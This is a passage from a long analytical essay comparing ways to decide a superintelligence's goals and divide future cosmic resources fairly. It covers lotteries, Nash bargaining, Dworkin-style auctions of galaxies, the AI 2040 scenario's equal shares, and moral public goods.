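Gibbard's theorem covers rules that use rankings, so it doesn't directly apply to Nash's rule, which uses numerical utilities. Ben's lie shows that Nash's rule isn't strategy-proof either. The theorem also counts a lie as successful if it would help a voter with at least one set of utilities that fits their true ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) studies a less demanding test, which doesn't count a lie as successful when the voter's ranking alone doesn't settle which lottery they prefer.

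The ban on ties is the condition most likely to fail here. Someone who wants a long life in a pleasant valley may not care what happens in other galaxies, and so may rank many outcomes equally. The best-known extension of the lottery to such cases is random serial dictatorship, which puts everybody in a random order. The first person narrows the possible outcomes to the ones they like best, the next person narrows those further, and so on. An easily satisfied winner would leave almost everything for later people to decide, until someone with plans for every galaxy had their turn.

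### The case for the lottery

Saunders argues that lottery voting gives each voter an equal chance of being decisive. Voters' chances of getting their way still differ, because an option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes. In the group of 100, everyone has a 1% chance of being picked, but a member of the group of 60 has a 60% chance of having their values carried out. A majority therefore has better odds, but it can't deny everyone else a chance.

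A lottery protects permanent minorities, whom majority rule can deny any influence. Electing representatives in proportion to votes doesn't solve the problem, because a 49% faction may still be unable to influence any decision if the elected body then uses majority voting. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) make this point in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, and argue that only methods that regularly use chance can give each group power in proportion to its size.

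The lottery also avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, as Nash's rule does. But Nash's rule needs each person's preferences between gambles, while a lottery needs only each person's favourite outcome, so it can include people whose values don't fit on a single numerical scale. Nobody can gain in a lottery by negotiating skilfully or by having less to lose if talks fail.

### One draw settles everything

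Heitzig and Simmons remark that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household. In their view, lotteries are fair because the results average out over many decisions. Amar (1995) relies on the same effect in *Lottery Voting*, which proposes that each electoral district choose its representative by drawing one ballot from a drum. A single district might get an odd result, but the legislature as a whole would be representative. In an earlier paper, Amar (1984) holds that lottery voting works only for choosing representatives, who then make the policy decisions.

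A superintelligence's goals may be settled only once. The group of 10 would then have a 90% chance of getting nothing, with no later draw to make up for it. Saunders's argument about permanent minorities is much weaker in this case, because a single draw can leave a group out forever, which the lottery was supposed to prevent.

One reply is that people who are indifferent to risk lose nothing by this, but most people probably aren't indifferent, though some with moral causes may be. A better reply is that the realistic alternative may be an unfair lottery, in which the first company or government to build the system chooses its goals. A fair draw would give people outside those organisations a chance and remove one reason to race. But the result would have to be impossible to cancel, because most people would want another draw as soon as they heard it.

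### The winner may be cruel

If one person in a thousand would use the future to torture others, a single draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing that about. A majority vote would exclude that outcome. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post about whose volition a superintelligence should extrapolate, rejects using any one person's volition because that person might be a psychopath.

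*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 post, takes the opposite view (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition"). It argues that dictators do many of their worst deeds to stay in power, and would not need to once their position was secure. They also have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. Such a person might torture a few thousand old enemies for eternity. That would be horrible, but the harm would outweigh the good in the rest of the universe only if they created vast numbers of new victims. In the discussion, the author is over 90% confident that Putin's CEV would lead to a good result, and guesses that Putin is around the 90th percentile for evil. If so, the odds should be better for a typical lottery winner.

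Several commenters disagree. Some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and someone who believes that sinners belong in hell might still want a hell after they stop believing in God. A purely selfish winner might use most of the resources to prolong their own life and keep only a small circle of people to dominate. One commenter would rather humanity went extinct than have Putin control a superintelligence.

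Nobody has good evidence about what people would want after such extreme reflection. The post also compares one person's values with extinction or the values of an inhuman machine, and it still treats broad representation as important. So it gives a reason to prefer the lottery to those outcomes, but little reason to prefer it to a bargain or a division of resources.

Designers could limit what any winner may do. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests a rule for a related proposal that would also work here. The machine would ignore a preference about another person unless the preference expressed concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. Designers could also guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) modelled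 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Under random dictatorship, some did worse than they would have with a chatbot that answered at random. Guaranteed minimums prevented this, but higher minimums reduced average welfare more, mainly because a few people were hard to protect.

People have no reason to lie if the limits on the winner are fixed in advance, since everyone can name their favourite permitted outcome. But if the limits depend on what people report, people can have a reason to exaggerate. For example, if the winner may not make anyone suffer too much, someone who mildly dislikes cathedrals has a reason to say that seeing one is agony. The lottery also can't settle what the limits should be, so people still have to agree on them.

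### The lottery can miss a compromise

A draw between Ana and Ben gives policy A half the time and policy B half the time, so Ana expects 6.5 and Ben 2.5. An 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A would raise these to 6.6 and 2.6. Both would prefer this lottery, but random dictatorship never selects C because C is nobody's favourite.

Gibbard proved that this problem has no complete solution. With at least three options, any strategy-proof scheme that doesn't always give the same person their way will sometimes produce a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one.

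If people's utilities can be compared, random dictatorship may lose an enormous amount of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the greatest possible total. The worst case arises when a small group cares intensely about something that nearly everyone else slightly opposes. They didn't find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. It may be more common among plans for the reachable resources, since a few people care a great deal about distant galaxies and most have hardly thought about them.

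One fix is to let people negotiate before the draw. If everybody prefers some compromise to the lottery, they can agree to it and hold the lottery only if somebody refuses. The lottery then becomes the disagreement point for bargaining. Other fixes keep the draw but change what it decides.

### Many small draws

If the hundred people divide their stock into 100 parts and hold a separate draw for each, the group of 10 still expects a tenth of the stock, but its chance of getting nothing falls from 90% to about 1 in 38,000. Holding a separate draw for every galaxy would come very close to giving everyone an equal share.

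Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a version of this lottery for AI systems that answer questions. The developer could draw one person and have the system answer everything as that person would like, or draw a new person for each question. They prove that everybody's expected welfare is the same either way. A single model whose answers vary at random can also match that expected welfare or come arbitrarily close to it. The proofs assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the answers.

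They also find that developers already do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, the developer hires people to compare pairs of answers and trains a model on their pooled choices. If the training questions resemble those the model later receives, the model's expected effect on welfare is the same as if it answered each question by picking one of these hired people at random and copying their choice.

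Splitting the lottery into many small draws reduces the risk but doesn't produce compromises. If two people toss a coin on each issue, they miss what both could gain if each gave way on the issue they care less about. Some questions also can't be split between draws. For example, a law on whether anyone may create minds that suffer can't change with every draw.

### A lottery that rewards agreement

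Heitzig and Simmons designed maximal partial consensus, a method that lets voters safely give up their share of the lottery in favour of a compromise. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 20 means the voter approves of the option if fewer than 20% of voters don't. The organiser works out who approves of what, then draws one ballot. The winner is the option with the most approval overall among those approved on that ballot.

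Suppose the groups of 60 and 30 both like a compromise almost as much as their favourites, while the group of 10 dislikes it. The 90 rate it at 20 and the 10 rate it at 0. Only 10% withhold approval, so all 90 approve. The compromise then has a 90% chance of winning, because a ballot drawn from any of the 90 selects it, and the favourite of the other 10 has a 10% chance. If everybody rates some compromise above 0, it is certain to win.

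In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, Heitzig and Simmons scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favourite. Average satisfaction was 57% with a simple random ballot, 61% with their method, and about 67% with several common majority methods.

But it no longer fully protects against lying. If 99 people rate a compromise at 20 and one person falsely rates it at 0, the compromise still has a 99% chance, and the holdout gains a 1% chance of their favourite. The others can deter this by rating the compromise at 1, so that a single refusal rules it out, but then one stubborn person can block the agreement for everyone.

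### Conditional random dictatorship

Another way to fix the lottery is to limit the winner's power. Salamanca studies this approach in *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, where the winner may demand any outcome that leaves the others no worse off than they would be without an agreement.

In Salamanca's example, an object is worth nothing to its seller and $10 to the only buyer. If the seller wins the draw, the price is $10, and if the buyer wins, it is zero. With equal chances of winning, each expects to gain $5, the same as if they traded at $5.

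Now suppose the seller pays a 60% tax on any income above $5. A seller who wins still charges $10 but keeps only $7. The draw gives the seller $3.50 on average and the buyer $5, while a fixed price of $5 would give them $5 each. So the conditional lottery can also miss a compromise.

Salamanca imagines extra options that turn the outer edge of the feasible set into a straight line through the compromise. A lottery between the two ends of the line then averages out to the compromise. Since the compromise is feasible without the extra options, Nash's independence condition requires choosing it in the real problem too. For two parties, this leads back to Nash bargaining. In the proof of Nash's theorem, the rescaled feasible set lies on or below the line where the gains add up to 2. A winner who could choose any point on that line would take (2, 0) or (0, 2), and a fair toss between these averages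 (1, 1), which is Nash's choice. So an equal chance at conditional power offers a moral reason for the equal weights in Nash's rule.

The condition protects people only as far as they would do well without an agreement. If they would otherwise live ordinary lives on Earth, no winner can take that away, but if they would otherwise go extinct, the winner can leave everyone else with something barely better than extinction.

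### The multimatum

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, replace the lottery with a short exchange of offers between two parties. They illustrate it with Caesar and Bibulus, the feuding consuls of Rome in 59 BC. It has four steps:

1. Caesar offers a set of policies.
2. Bibulus picks a policy from the set, which ends the procedure, or rejects the whole set.
3. If he rejects it, he must offer a set at least as large as Caesar's.
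4. Caesar must pick a policy from Bibulus's set.

The size rule gives Caesar a reason to be generous. Suppose the policies are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Caesar wants the lowest possible number while Bibulus wants the highest. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.4, Bibulus can reply with everything from 0.6 to 1, and the best Caesar can then get is 0.6. Caesar's best opening is to offer everything from 0 to 0.5, because Bibulus can then do no better than accept the midpoint, 0.5.

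Echenique and Núñez score a policy for each party by the fraction of all possible policies that the party likes no more than that one. A compromise is a policy that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. Their main result is that if both parties play rationally at every step, the possible outcomes are exactly the compromises. At a compromise the two scores are equal, and each is at least one half. The result requires a continuous range of policies, few ties, and, for each party, some policy near any compromise that the party would like better.

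The referee needs to know the sizes of the sets but not either party's preferences. But Caesar and Bibulus need to know each other's preferences to play well, and Echenique and Núñez expect the procedure to be difficult to extend to many parties. The procedure also has no disagreement point yet, so neither party can opt out.

Measuring the sets is hard. If the two parties are dividing a stock of resources and the referee measures each range of shares by its width, they split the stock equally. If the referee instead measures ranges by the square of Caesar's share, Caesar gets about 71%. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can make any efficient outcome the compromise, provided the outcome is neither party's ideal. There is no obvious way to count possible futures, so whoever chose the measure would have great influence over the result.

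## Giving every person an equal share of future resources

Nash bargaining and random dictatorship both produce one plan for everything. People could instead divide the resources equally and let each person decide what happens to their share. Someone who owned two galaxies might fill one with forests and leave the other empty, and the superintelligence would do as they asked without consulting anybody else. It would still do some work for everyone, such as keeping owners out of each other's territory, and people would still need shared rules about things like cruelty.

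When people divide resources equally, each group controls a share proportional to its size. Nash bargaining gives the same result if everybody gets nothing without an agreement, but equal division doesn't require anyone to know the parties' utilities or what would happen if talks failed. People also don't have to report what they want before the division, so they can't gain by lying about it.

Dividing a resource equally is easy when every part of it is alike, but stars differ. People could start using a nearby star within decades, while a galaxy millions of light-years away would take millions of years to reach. Some people may mind the wait, while others may care only about the amount of matter. Giving everyone the same mixture of near and distant stars would treat them equally, but many people would immediately want to swap.

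### Dworkin's auction

In *What Is Equality? Part 2*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1981) imagines shipwreck survivors on a rich, uninhabited island. They expect to be there for many years, none of them has a prior claim to anything, and they agree to divide everything equally. The division fails Dworkin's test if anyone prefers another person's bundle of resources to their own.

Economists call a division that passes this test envy-free. If person *i* receives the bundle *x*ᵢ and values bundles according to the utility *u*ᵢ, then a division is envy-free when

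*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) for every two people *i* and *j*.

Each person judges all the bundles by their own standards, so the test doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. Someone who would rather have had a neighbour's field counts as envious even if they feel no resentment.

Dworkin requires more of a fair division than passing the envy test. If somebody traded everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret and gave everyone the same amount, no one would envy anyone else's share. But a survivor who hated both could fairly complain that the division suited other people's tastes.

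Dworkin's solution is an auction. Every survivor gets the same number of clamshells, which are worthless except as money. An auctioneer lists the things on the island and proposes a price for each, and anyone can ask to have something sold in smaller pieces. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change their bids. The survivor who hates claret can now bid for other things before anyone trades them away.

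The auction equalises resources but lets satisfaction differ. Someone who wants to create as many happy beings as possible could use any number of galaxies, while someone who wants a house and a garden needs hardly any resources. Making the two equally satisfied could mean giving almost everything to the first. Under Dworkin's rule, both start with the same budget, however ambitious their plans, and the price of each thing reflects how much other people want it.

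Disabilities are different because people don't choose them. Dworkin asks how much insurance people would have bought, out of equal budgets, if they had all faced the same risk of disability. He would then use taxes to pay compensation at about that level.

### A small auction between two people

Suppose Chloe and Dev are dividing 10 near stars and 25 distant ones. Chloe is impatient and values a near star six times as much as a distant one, while Dev values a near star twice as much as a distant one. Each has 100 tokens, which they can spend only on stars.

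The auctioneer might start with a price of 5 for a near star and 6 for a distant one. Both people then spend all their tokens on near stars, and each asks for 20 when only 10 exist. At prices of 15 and 2, each asks for 50 distant stars when only 25 exist. At prices of 10 and 4, everything sells. Chloe gets more value per token from near stars, so she buys all 10. Dev gets more value per token from distant stars, so he buys all 25.

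| Bundle | Value to Chloe | Value to Dev |
|---|---|---|
| 10 near stars (Chloe's purchase) | 60 | 20 |
| 25 distant stars (Dev's purchase) | 25 | 25 |
| Half of each kind | 42.5 | 22.5 |

Chloe and Dev each prefer their own bundle to the other's. Both do better than they would by splitting each kind of star in half. The two columns have separate units, so the table doesn't show that Chloe is happier than Dev.

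Each person's result depends on what the other one wants. If Dev valued a near star five times as much as a distant one, the price of near stars would rise to about 13.3 and the price of distant ones would fall to about 2.7. Chloe could then afford only 7.5 near stars (assuming two people can share one), and the value of her bundle would fall from 60 to 45. Although she has done nothing wrong, Dworkin thinks it is fair for her to bear that loss, because every near star she takes is one that Dev would have liked to have.

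### Equal incomes

In *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency*, Varian (1974) calls a division fair if it is both envy-free and efficient, and shows how a market can produce such a division. Everyone starts with an equal claim on all the goods, then trades at prices where people want to buy exactly what is available. Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Dworkin's auction is one way to reach it.

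Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because everybody has the same budget and faces the same prices. Chloe could have bought Dev's bundle but chose her own, so she likes hers at least as much.

The division is also efficient, in that no other division could make Chloe better off without making Dev worse off. Suppose one did. Her new bundle must cost more than 100 tokens, or she would have bought it in the first place. His must cost at least 100, because otherwise he could have bought it along with something extra. The two bundles would then cost more than 200 tokens in total, which is impossible because all the stars together cost exactly 200.

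This argument assumes that each person cares only about their own bundle. If Dev is horrified by what Chloe does with her stars, both might welcome a deal in which Dev gives her two distant stars in return for a promise not to do it. The auction doesn't produce these deals, although the two could still make them afterwards.

Work also complicates the theory. Efficiency may require a skilled surgeon to work long hours, and the surgeon may envy a poet's free time. Paying the surgeon more may make the poet envious instead, and sometimes no efficient division avoids both kinds of envy. Distant stars are a much easier case because nobody made them and machines would do the work of developing them. The shipwreck story fits unclaimed galaxies quite well, though it is rather far-fetched as a picture of present economies.

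Things that can't be split cause another problem. If Chloe and Dev both want one particular galaxy above everything else, whoever misses out may envy the other. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) deals with a similar problem for jobs by giving people equal budgets to spend on chances of getting each job. Nobody envies anyone else's set of chances, although a person who loses the draw may well envy the winner.

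### The division in AI 2040

The fullest recent plan for dividing space is in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe the division that follows. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group kept this material out of the main scenario because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange to read about which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies.

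Everyone would receive tickets for distant parts of the universe. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040* says each person's allotment would be worth, on average, one ten-billionth of the reachable resources. *If the stars were given out today* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On those figures, the average allotment would be about two galaxies.

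Tickets can give people equal claims on resources that are hard to divide equally. Galaxies differ enormously in size and distance, and no one could sort them into ten billion matching bundles, but everyone can have the same chance of getting each one. Some tickets will win much more than others, which brings back some of the risk of random dictatorship, but the risk is far smaller because there are billions of prizes instead of one. People who dislike this risk could agree before the draw to pool their winnings. If a million people did so, each would end up with something very close to the average.

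*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical post, describes several other parts of the design:

- People may sell their claims, including in exchange for assets on Earth.
- The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- One version reserves 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically.
- Another possibility is to release the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

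Free sale is the most disputed of these. The epilogue accepts that people who are rich before superintelligence may end up owning much of space, because they can buy other people's claims. Dworkin's survivors bid with nothing but their clamshells, whereas here people would start with equal shares of space but unequal wealth on Earth. Someone who sells two galaxies for a house presumably prefers the house, but they may still envy the buyer, who has the galaxies and plenty of money left.

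The scheme also depends on people respecting each other's claims. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, the news might not reach nearby galaxies for millions of years.

The reserved 10% could make the shares very unequal. If ten billion people shared the other 90% and a million of them also qualified as altruists, each altruist would get more than a thousand times as much as an ordinary person. If a billion qualified, each would get about twice as much. According to the critical post, the reward is unlikely to work, because people who fear permanent inequality will try to get rich instead of being good and hoping for a prize. The post also argues that people could easily game any measure of altruism.

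Staged release seems easier to defend. People can correct mistakes between rounds, as the critical post says, and can include anyone born since the last round. Waiting also does little harm when the resources are very far away. People can launch a probe to a galaxy millions of light-years away now and spend the next thousand years deciding who will own what it finds. But each later round can happen only if some institution survives to hold it and the owners from earlier rounds haven't become powerful enough to take the remaining resources.

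### Reasons for the design

The main reason the critical post reports for equal shares is that they would discourage people from competing for power before the division. If people expect bargaining power to determine who gets what, they will spend the years when AI is improving fastest trying to strengthen their positions instead of cooperating to reduce the risks. A promise of equal shares removes much of the reward for this, since a country that gets ahead in AI doesn't get a larger part of the universe. The critic accepts this reasoning but thinks letting people sell their shares freely undermines it. If money can buy galaxies later, people have a strong reason to get as much money as possible now, and to oppose any safety measure that might delay their profits.

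Another reason is political. The scenario's authors and the critic both think governments will not seriously consider massive redistribution of existing wealth. Dividing unclaimed galaxies takes nothing from existing owners. One commenter under the critical post is more optimistic about redistribution. People now defend inequality as a reward for hard work and talent, or as something markets need, and neither defence would make sense once AI did all the work. Many people also oppose redistribution because they hope to become rich themselves, and that hope would disappear too.

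Equal shares are also easy to explain, because the principle is just that everyone gets the same. This matters a lot if billions of people have to accept the arrangement. A participant in the AI 2040 discussion requires that an ordinary, fairly smart person be able to read one paragraph about the plan and see why it is fair. The participant likes extrapolated volition but doesn't yet have such a paragraph for it.

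A more direct argument for equality starts from the critical post's claim that extra resources would provide years of life as well as luxuries. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so a mind that runs on energy could live roughly a thousand times as long. People soon tire of larger houses, but they might not tire of living. If extra resources would extend lives this way, an unequal division would mean that some people die much sooner than others because they happened not to be rich when superintelligence arrived.

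Another objection is that the division may come too early. A commenter asks why the negotiators in the scenario don't have their AI systems work out what an ideal civilisation would look like before they sign a treaty about space. One of the scenario's authors replies that this is basically the right approach if the AI systems are good enough at philosophy, but concedes that making them so may be very difficult. The authors sketched a particular division to show what a solution might look like. Equal shares therefore look more like a fallback than an ideal, most useful when people can't wait for moral philosophy to reach an answer or wouldn't all accept it.

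### Income, capital and shares that people buy

The scenario also includes a citizen's dividend, which begins long before anyone divides the galaxies. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the government ties the payment to the amount of computing power, so it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That would make everyone rich by present standards. But a dividend provides only income, and whoever controls the assets still decides what they produce and whether the payments continue.

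Universal basic capital gives people a stake in the assets themselves. In some versions, everyone gets shares in companies or in an investment fund. In others, the state holds the fund and pays people part of the returns, much as Alaska does with its oil money. Giving people shares is closer to the division in AI 2040, because they own something and may be able to vote on how managers use it. A state-held fund protects people from selling their shares for too little but gives them less control. Neither gives a person a region of space to run as they like. A shareholder with one ten-billionth of a company that owns every galaxy has one vote in ten billion on what to do with all of them, so most of the questions about voting and bargaining still apply.

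Bostrom's Open Global Investment model is further from equality, because people have to buy their shares. In one version, a publicly traded American company develops advanced AI, and individuals and national investment funds around the world can invest in it. Bostrom presents this as a practical arrangement that uses familiar laws and institutions, not as an ideal one. It spreads ownership well beyond the company's founders and its home country. Foreign governments that own part of the company may also be less inclined to start a rival project.

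But someone who invests a billion dollars gets a million times as much as someone who invests a thousand, and someone with no savings gets nothing. The girl in the Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear the risk without owning any shares, unless her government or someone else bought them for her. A government could fix this by buying shares and giving them out equally, which would turn the model into a form of universal basic capital.

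### Should dogmatic people get galaxies?

An equal division would give galaxies to people with terrible values as well as to people with good ones. A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* notes that about a quarter of the world's people are Muslim, and that many others are religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics. The commenter doubts that giving such people large fractions of the universe is a good idea, and adds that some owners might want to create beings who would worship them.

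The religious statistic is weak evidence, since religious affiliation is a poor predictor of what someone would do with a galaxy. But the worry doesn't depend on it, because any owner who never reconsiders their values may achieve far less with a galaxy than they could have. The scenario's rules against slavery and torture don't prevent this loss. For example, a galaxy full of people endlessly copying out the same text might not break any rule.

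Another participant gives the liberal reply. People once fought frequent wars over religion, and each side thought it had excellent reasons to stop the other from winning. Agreeing to live and let live turned out better than most of the other deals they tried. If people refuse to tolerate each other's use of space, the likely alternative is an all-out struggle over whose ideas control the future, and there is no good reason to expect the best ideas to win. The participant also suggests that the rules could give people a right to leave a community they have come to reject.

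This participant also expects dogma to fade, and would be surprised if settlers kept exactly the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. Over trillions of years, the culture that first settled a galaxy would matter much less than how its ideas developed afterwards.

A third participant replies that AI could stop this from happening. A believer could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, and a capable assistant would succeed. The liberal participant thinks few people would do this, because it takes an odd combination of religious orthodoxy and careful planning for the arrival of superintelligence. The critic replies that it takes no planning. Among billions of believers, somebody would try it, and others would copy them to prove they were just as loyal. Communities have spread other methods of enforcing faith, such as the threat of hell, in the same way.

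The critic seems right about this. Beliefs have changed partly because children misunderstood their parents, rulers died, and travellers brought back new ideas. A machine that never dies or forgets could guard against all of these. History therefore supports the argument for toleration better than the argument that dogma won't last. Toleration ended wars between people who continued to disagree, so it can keep the peace even if they never agree.

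The liberal participant suggests a rule that nobody may permanently commit to a set of values without some awareness of what they are giving up. Another participant mentions extrapolated volition as an alternative to the live-and-let-live arrangement. The liberal participant is sympathetic, but notes the common objection that a person who had thought for a thousand years might want things their present self would find alien. The participant would therefore have the AI consider what someone's future self would do if it were trying to help their present self, and act only where many possible future selves agree. Designers could also combine the two approaches by applying this extrapolation within each share, so that the owner would still direct the share but would benefit from longer thought. How much this helps depends on whether owners can refuse it. A fanatic would probably refuse, and forcing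 it on everyone would give its designers a good deal of power over every galaxy.

The objection also applies to random dictatorship and, at least in the simple case with one stock of resources, to Nash bargaining, since both give dogmatic people influence in proportion to their numbers. Giving them less would mean abandoning equal weight for every person and having someone judge whose values are good enough. Equal shares do at least confine each owner's mistakes to that owner's territory. This is a fairly strong defence if the owner only wastes a galaxy, but a much weaker one if the galaxy contains beings who never agreed to live there.

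## When the three proposals give different results

In the example of 100 people and one stock of resources, the three proposals can give everybody the same expected utility. This changes if people care about risk or if there is something they all value.

### A case where all three agree

This example has the same groups of 60, 30 and 10. Each person's utility equals the fraction of the stock that goes to their group's values, so twice as much is twice as good. Economists call such preferences linear in resources. Without an agreement, everyone gets nothing.

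If the members of each group pool their equal shares, the groups control 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the stock. Under the lottery, those are their chances of controlling all of it, so their expected utilities are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

For Nash bargaining, call the groups' fractions *x*, *y* and *z*. The Nash product is largest where its logarithm is largest, and the logarithm is

60 ln *x* + 30 ln *y* + 10 ln *z*.

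A little more for the first group raises this by 60/*x* per unit, and the rates for the other two groups are 30/*y* and 10/*z*. If one rate were higher than another, moving some of the stock toward the group with the higher rate would raise the product. At the best split, the rates are therefore equal:

60/*x* = 30/*y* = 10/*z*.

Since the fractions add up to 1, they must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Attitudes to risk

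Now suppose each person's utility is the square root of their group's fraction of the stock, so that a quarter of the stock is half as good as all of it. Or suppose utility is the square of that fraction, so that half the stock is a quarter as good as all of it. The kind of utility Nash used is derived from people's choices between gambles, so these curves describe how people feel about risk.

| Utility of a fraction *s* | Sure split (groups of 60, 30, 10) | Lottery (groups of 60, 30, 10) | Nash bargaining picks |
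|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Either |
| √*s* | 0.77, 0.55, 0.32 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | The sure split |
| *s*² | 0.36, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | The lottery |

With square-root utilities, everyone prefers the average of several splits to a lottery over them, so lotteries can't improve the result under Nash's rule. Taking square roots halves the logarithm of the product of utilities, so the same split remains best.

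When each party's utility is the square of its share, the three utilities from any split add up to at most 1, because squaring a fraction makes it smaller. A lottery for the whole stock gives expected utilities that add up to 1, and the parties can divide that total however they like by changing the odds. They are again dividing 1 into three parts, so Nash's rule picks odds of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The smallest group's expected utility is ten times what it would get from a guaranteed tenth of the stock.

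*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes someone with preferences of the second kind. This person thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so they would rather have a 50% chance of all the reachable matter than be sure of half. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. Many others would be averse to risk. For example, someone who just wants one immortal copy of themselves would give up almost any chance of ruling the universe to guarantee that copy, much as people buy insurance.

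If people can make binding deals, it matters less whether they start with equal shares or a lottery. People who like risk can bet their shares against each other, and people who dislike risk can agree before the lottery is drawn to split the prize.

People's preferences may also change as they get richer. Suppose the group of 60 mostly wants comfortable lives, which take 1% of the stock and give its members a utility of 1. The other 99% would add only about 0.1. Nash's rule then gives this group 1% of the stock, while the groups of 30 and 10 get about 74% and 25%. But if the 60 are already comfortable when the bargaining starts, they can gain only the extra 0.1. Nash's rule doesn't depend on the unit in which people measure their gains, so it now gives them 60% of the stock. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, also notes that people might settle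 for very little today but demand much more once they are rich.

Nobody knows which curve will describe most people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that linear preferences will probably matter most, because very rich people will quickly satisfy their other wants. These preferences could still be selfish, such as wanting to live twice as long or to collect galaxies. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth earns, which suggests that being very rich has not so far led people to spend mostly on moral causes.

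### A project that everyone values

Suppose preferences are linear again, but there is now also a shared project. Each unit spent on it is worth 0.8 to every member of every group, while a unit spent on a group's own values is still worth 1 to its members and nothing to anyone else.

Nash's rule puts the whole stock into the project, and everyone gets 0.8. Moving a hundredth of the stock from the project to the values of the group of 60 would raise its members from 0.8 to 0.802 but lower the other forty people to 0.792. The Nash product would fall by about 22%, because the forty larger losses outweigh the sixty small gains. Moving the same amount to a smaller group's values would lower the product even more.

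The rule allocates the whole stock to the project as long as the project is worth at least 0.6 per unit. If it were worth 0.5, the rule would allocate 80% of the stock to it and the rest to the values of the group of 60. The groups would then get 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so none would do worse than with separate shares.

If people with separate shares can't make a deal, they won't spend anything on the project, because each of them gets 1 from a unit spent on their own values and only 0.8 from a unit spent on the project. The winner of a lottery won't spend anything on it either, for the same reason.

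| What happens | Group of 60 | Group of 30 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, no deal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lottery, no deal (expected) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Everyone funds the project | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the groups of 30 and 10 fund it | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

All three groups would sign a contract to fund the project together, but the contract has to be binding. As the last row shows, if the groups of 30 and 10 fund the project without the group of 60, the group of 30 still gains a little and the group of 10 gets more than three times what it otherwise would. So if the group of 60 expects the other two to go ahead, it does best by keeping its own share. Under the lottery, the groups would have to sign before the draw and hold the winner to the contract afterwards.

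Nash's rule avoids this problem only if it has accurate information. If the group of 60 falsely reports that the project is worthless to it, the rule spends 60% of the stock on that group's values and 40% on the project. The group's members actually get 0.92, the same as if they had refused to contribute.

*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of Nash's rule for people who pay into a common fund. The rule raises each person's utility to the power of their contribution, then multiplies the results together. One of the paper's examples is an Italian scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to a single organisation. If taxpayers could instead list every organisation they approve of, the money could go where their lists overlap.

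Brandl and colleagues proved that the rule is efficient and never needs to spend anyone's money on a project they consider worthless. They also proved that if someone contributes an extra euro, spending on projects they value at all rises by at least a euro. But under this guarantee, a project someone values at 0.8 counts the same as one they value at 1. If the group of 60 contributes its 0.6 of the stock, spending on things it values rises by 0.6, but its utility rises by only 0.48, and it could have had 0.6 by keeping the resources. A stronger guarantee, based on each person's favourite project, is incompatible with efficiency.

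### Moral public goods

A moral public good is something, such as an end to factory farming, that many people want for moral reasons, whoever brings it about. People can be glad that the inhabitants of a distant galaxy are happy without ever going there, so much of what people want from distant resources may be moral public goods. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that shared projects to produce these goods could largely determine how good the future is.

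In the essay's simplest example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", meaning whatever everyone values, perhaps a civilisation of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium. If everyone acts alone, they all choose simulations and each person gets a value of 1. If they all switch to consensium, each person gets a value of one thousandth from every one of the million galaxies, for a total of 1,000.

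A second model adds ordinary comforts. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each has the utility

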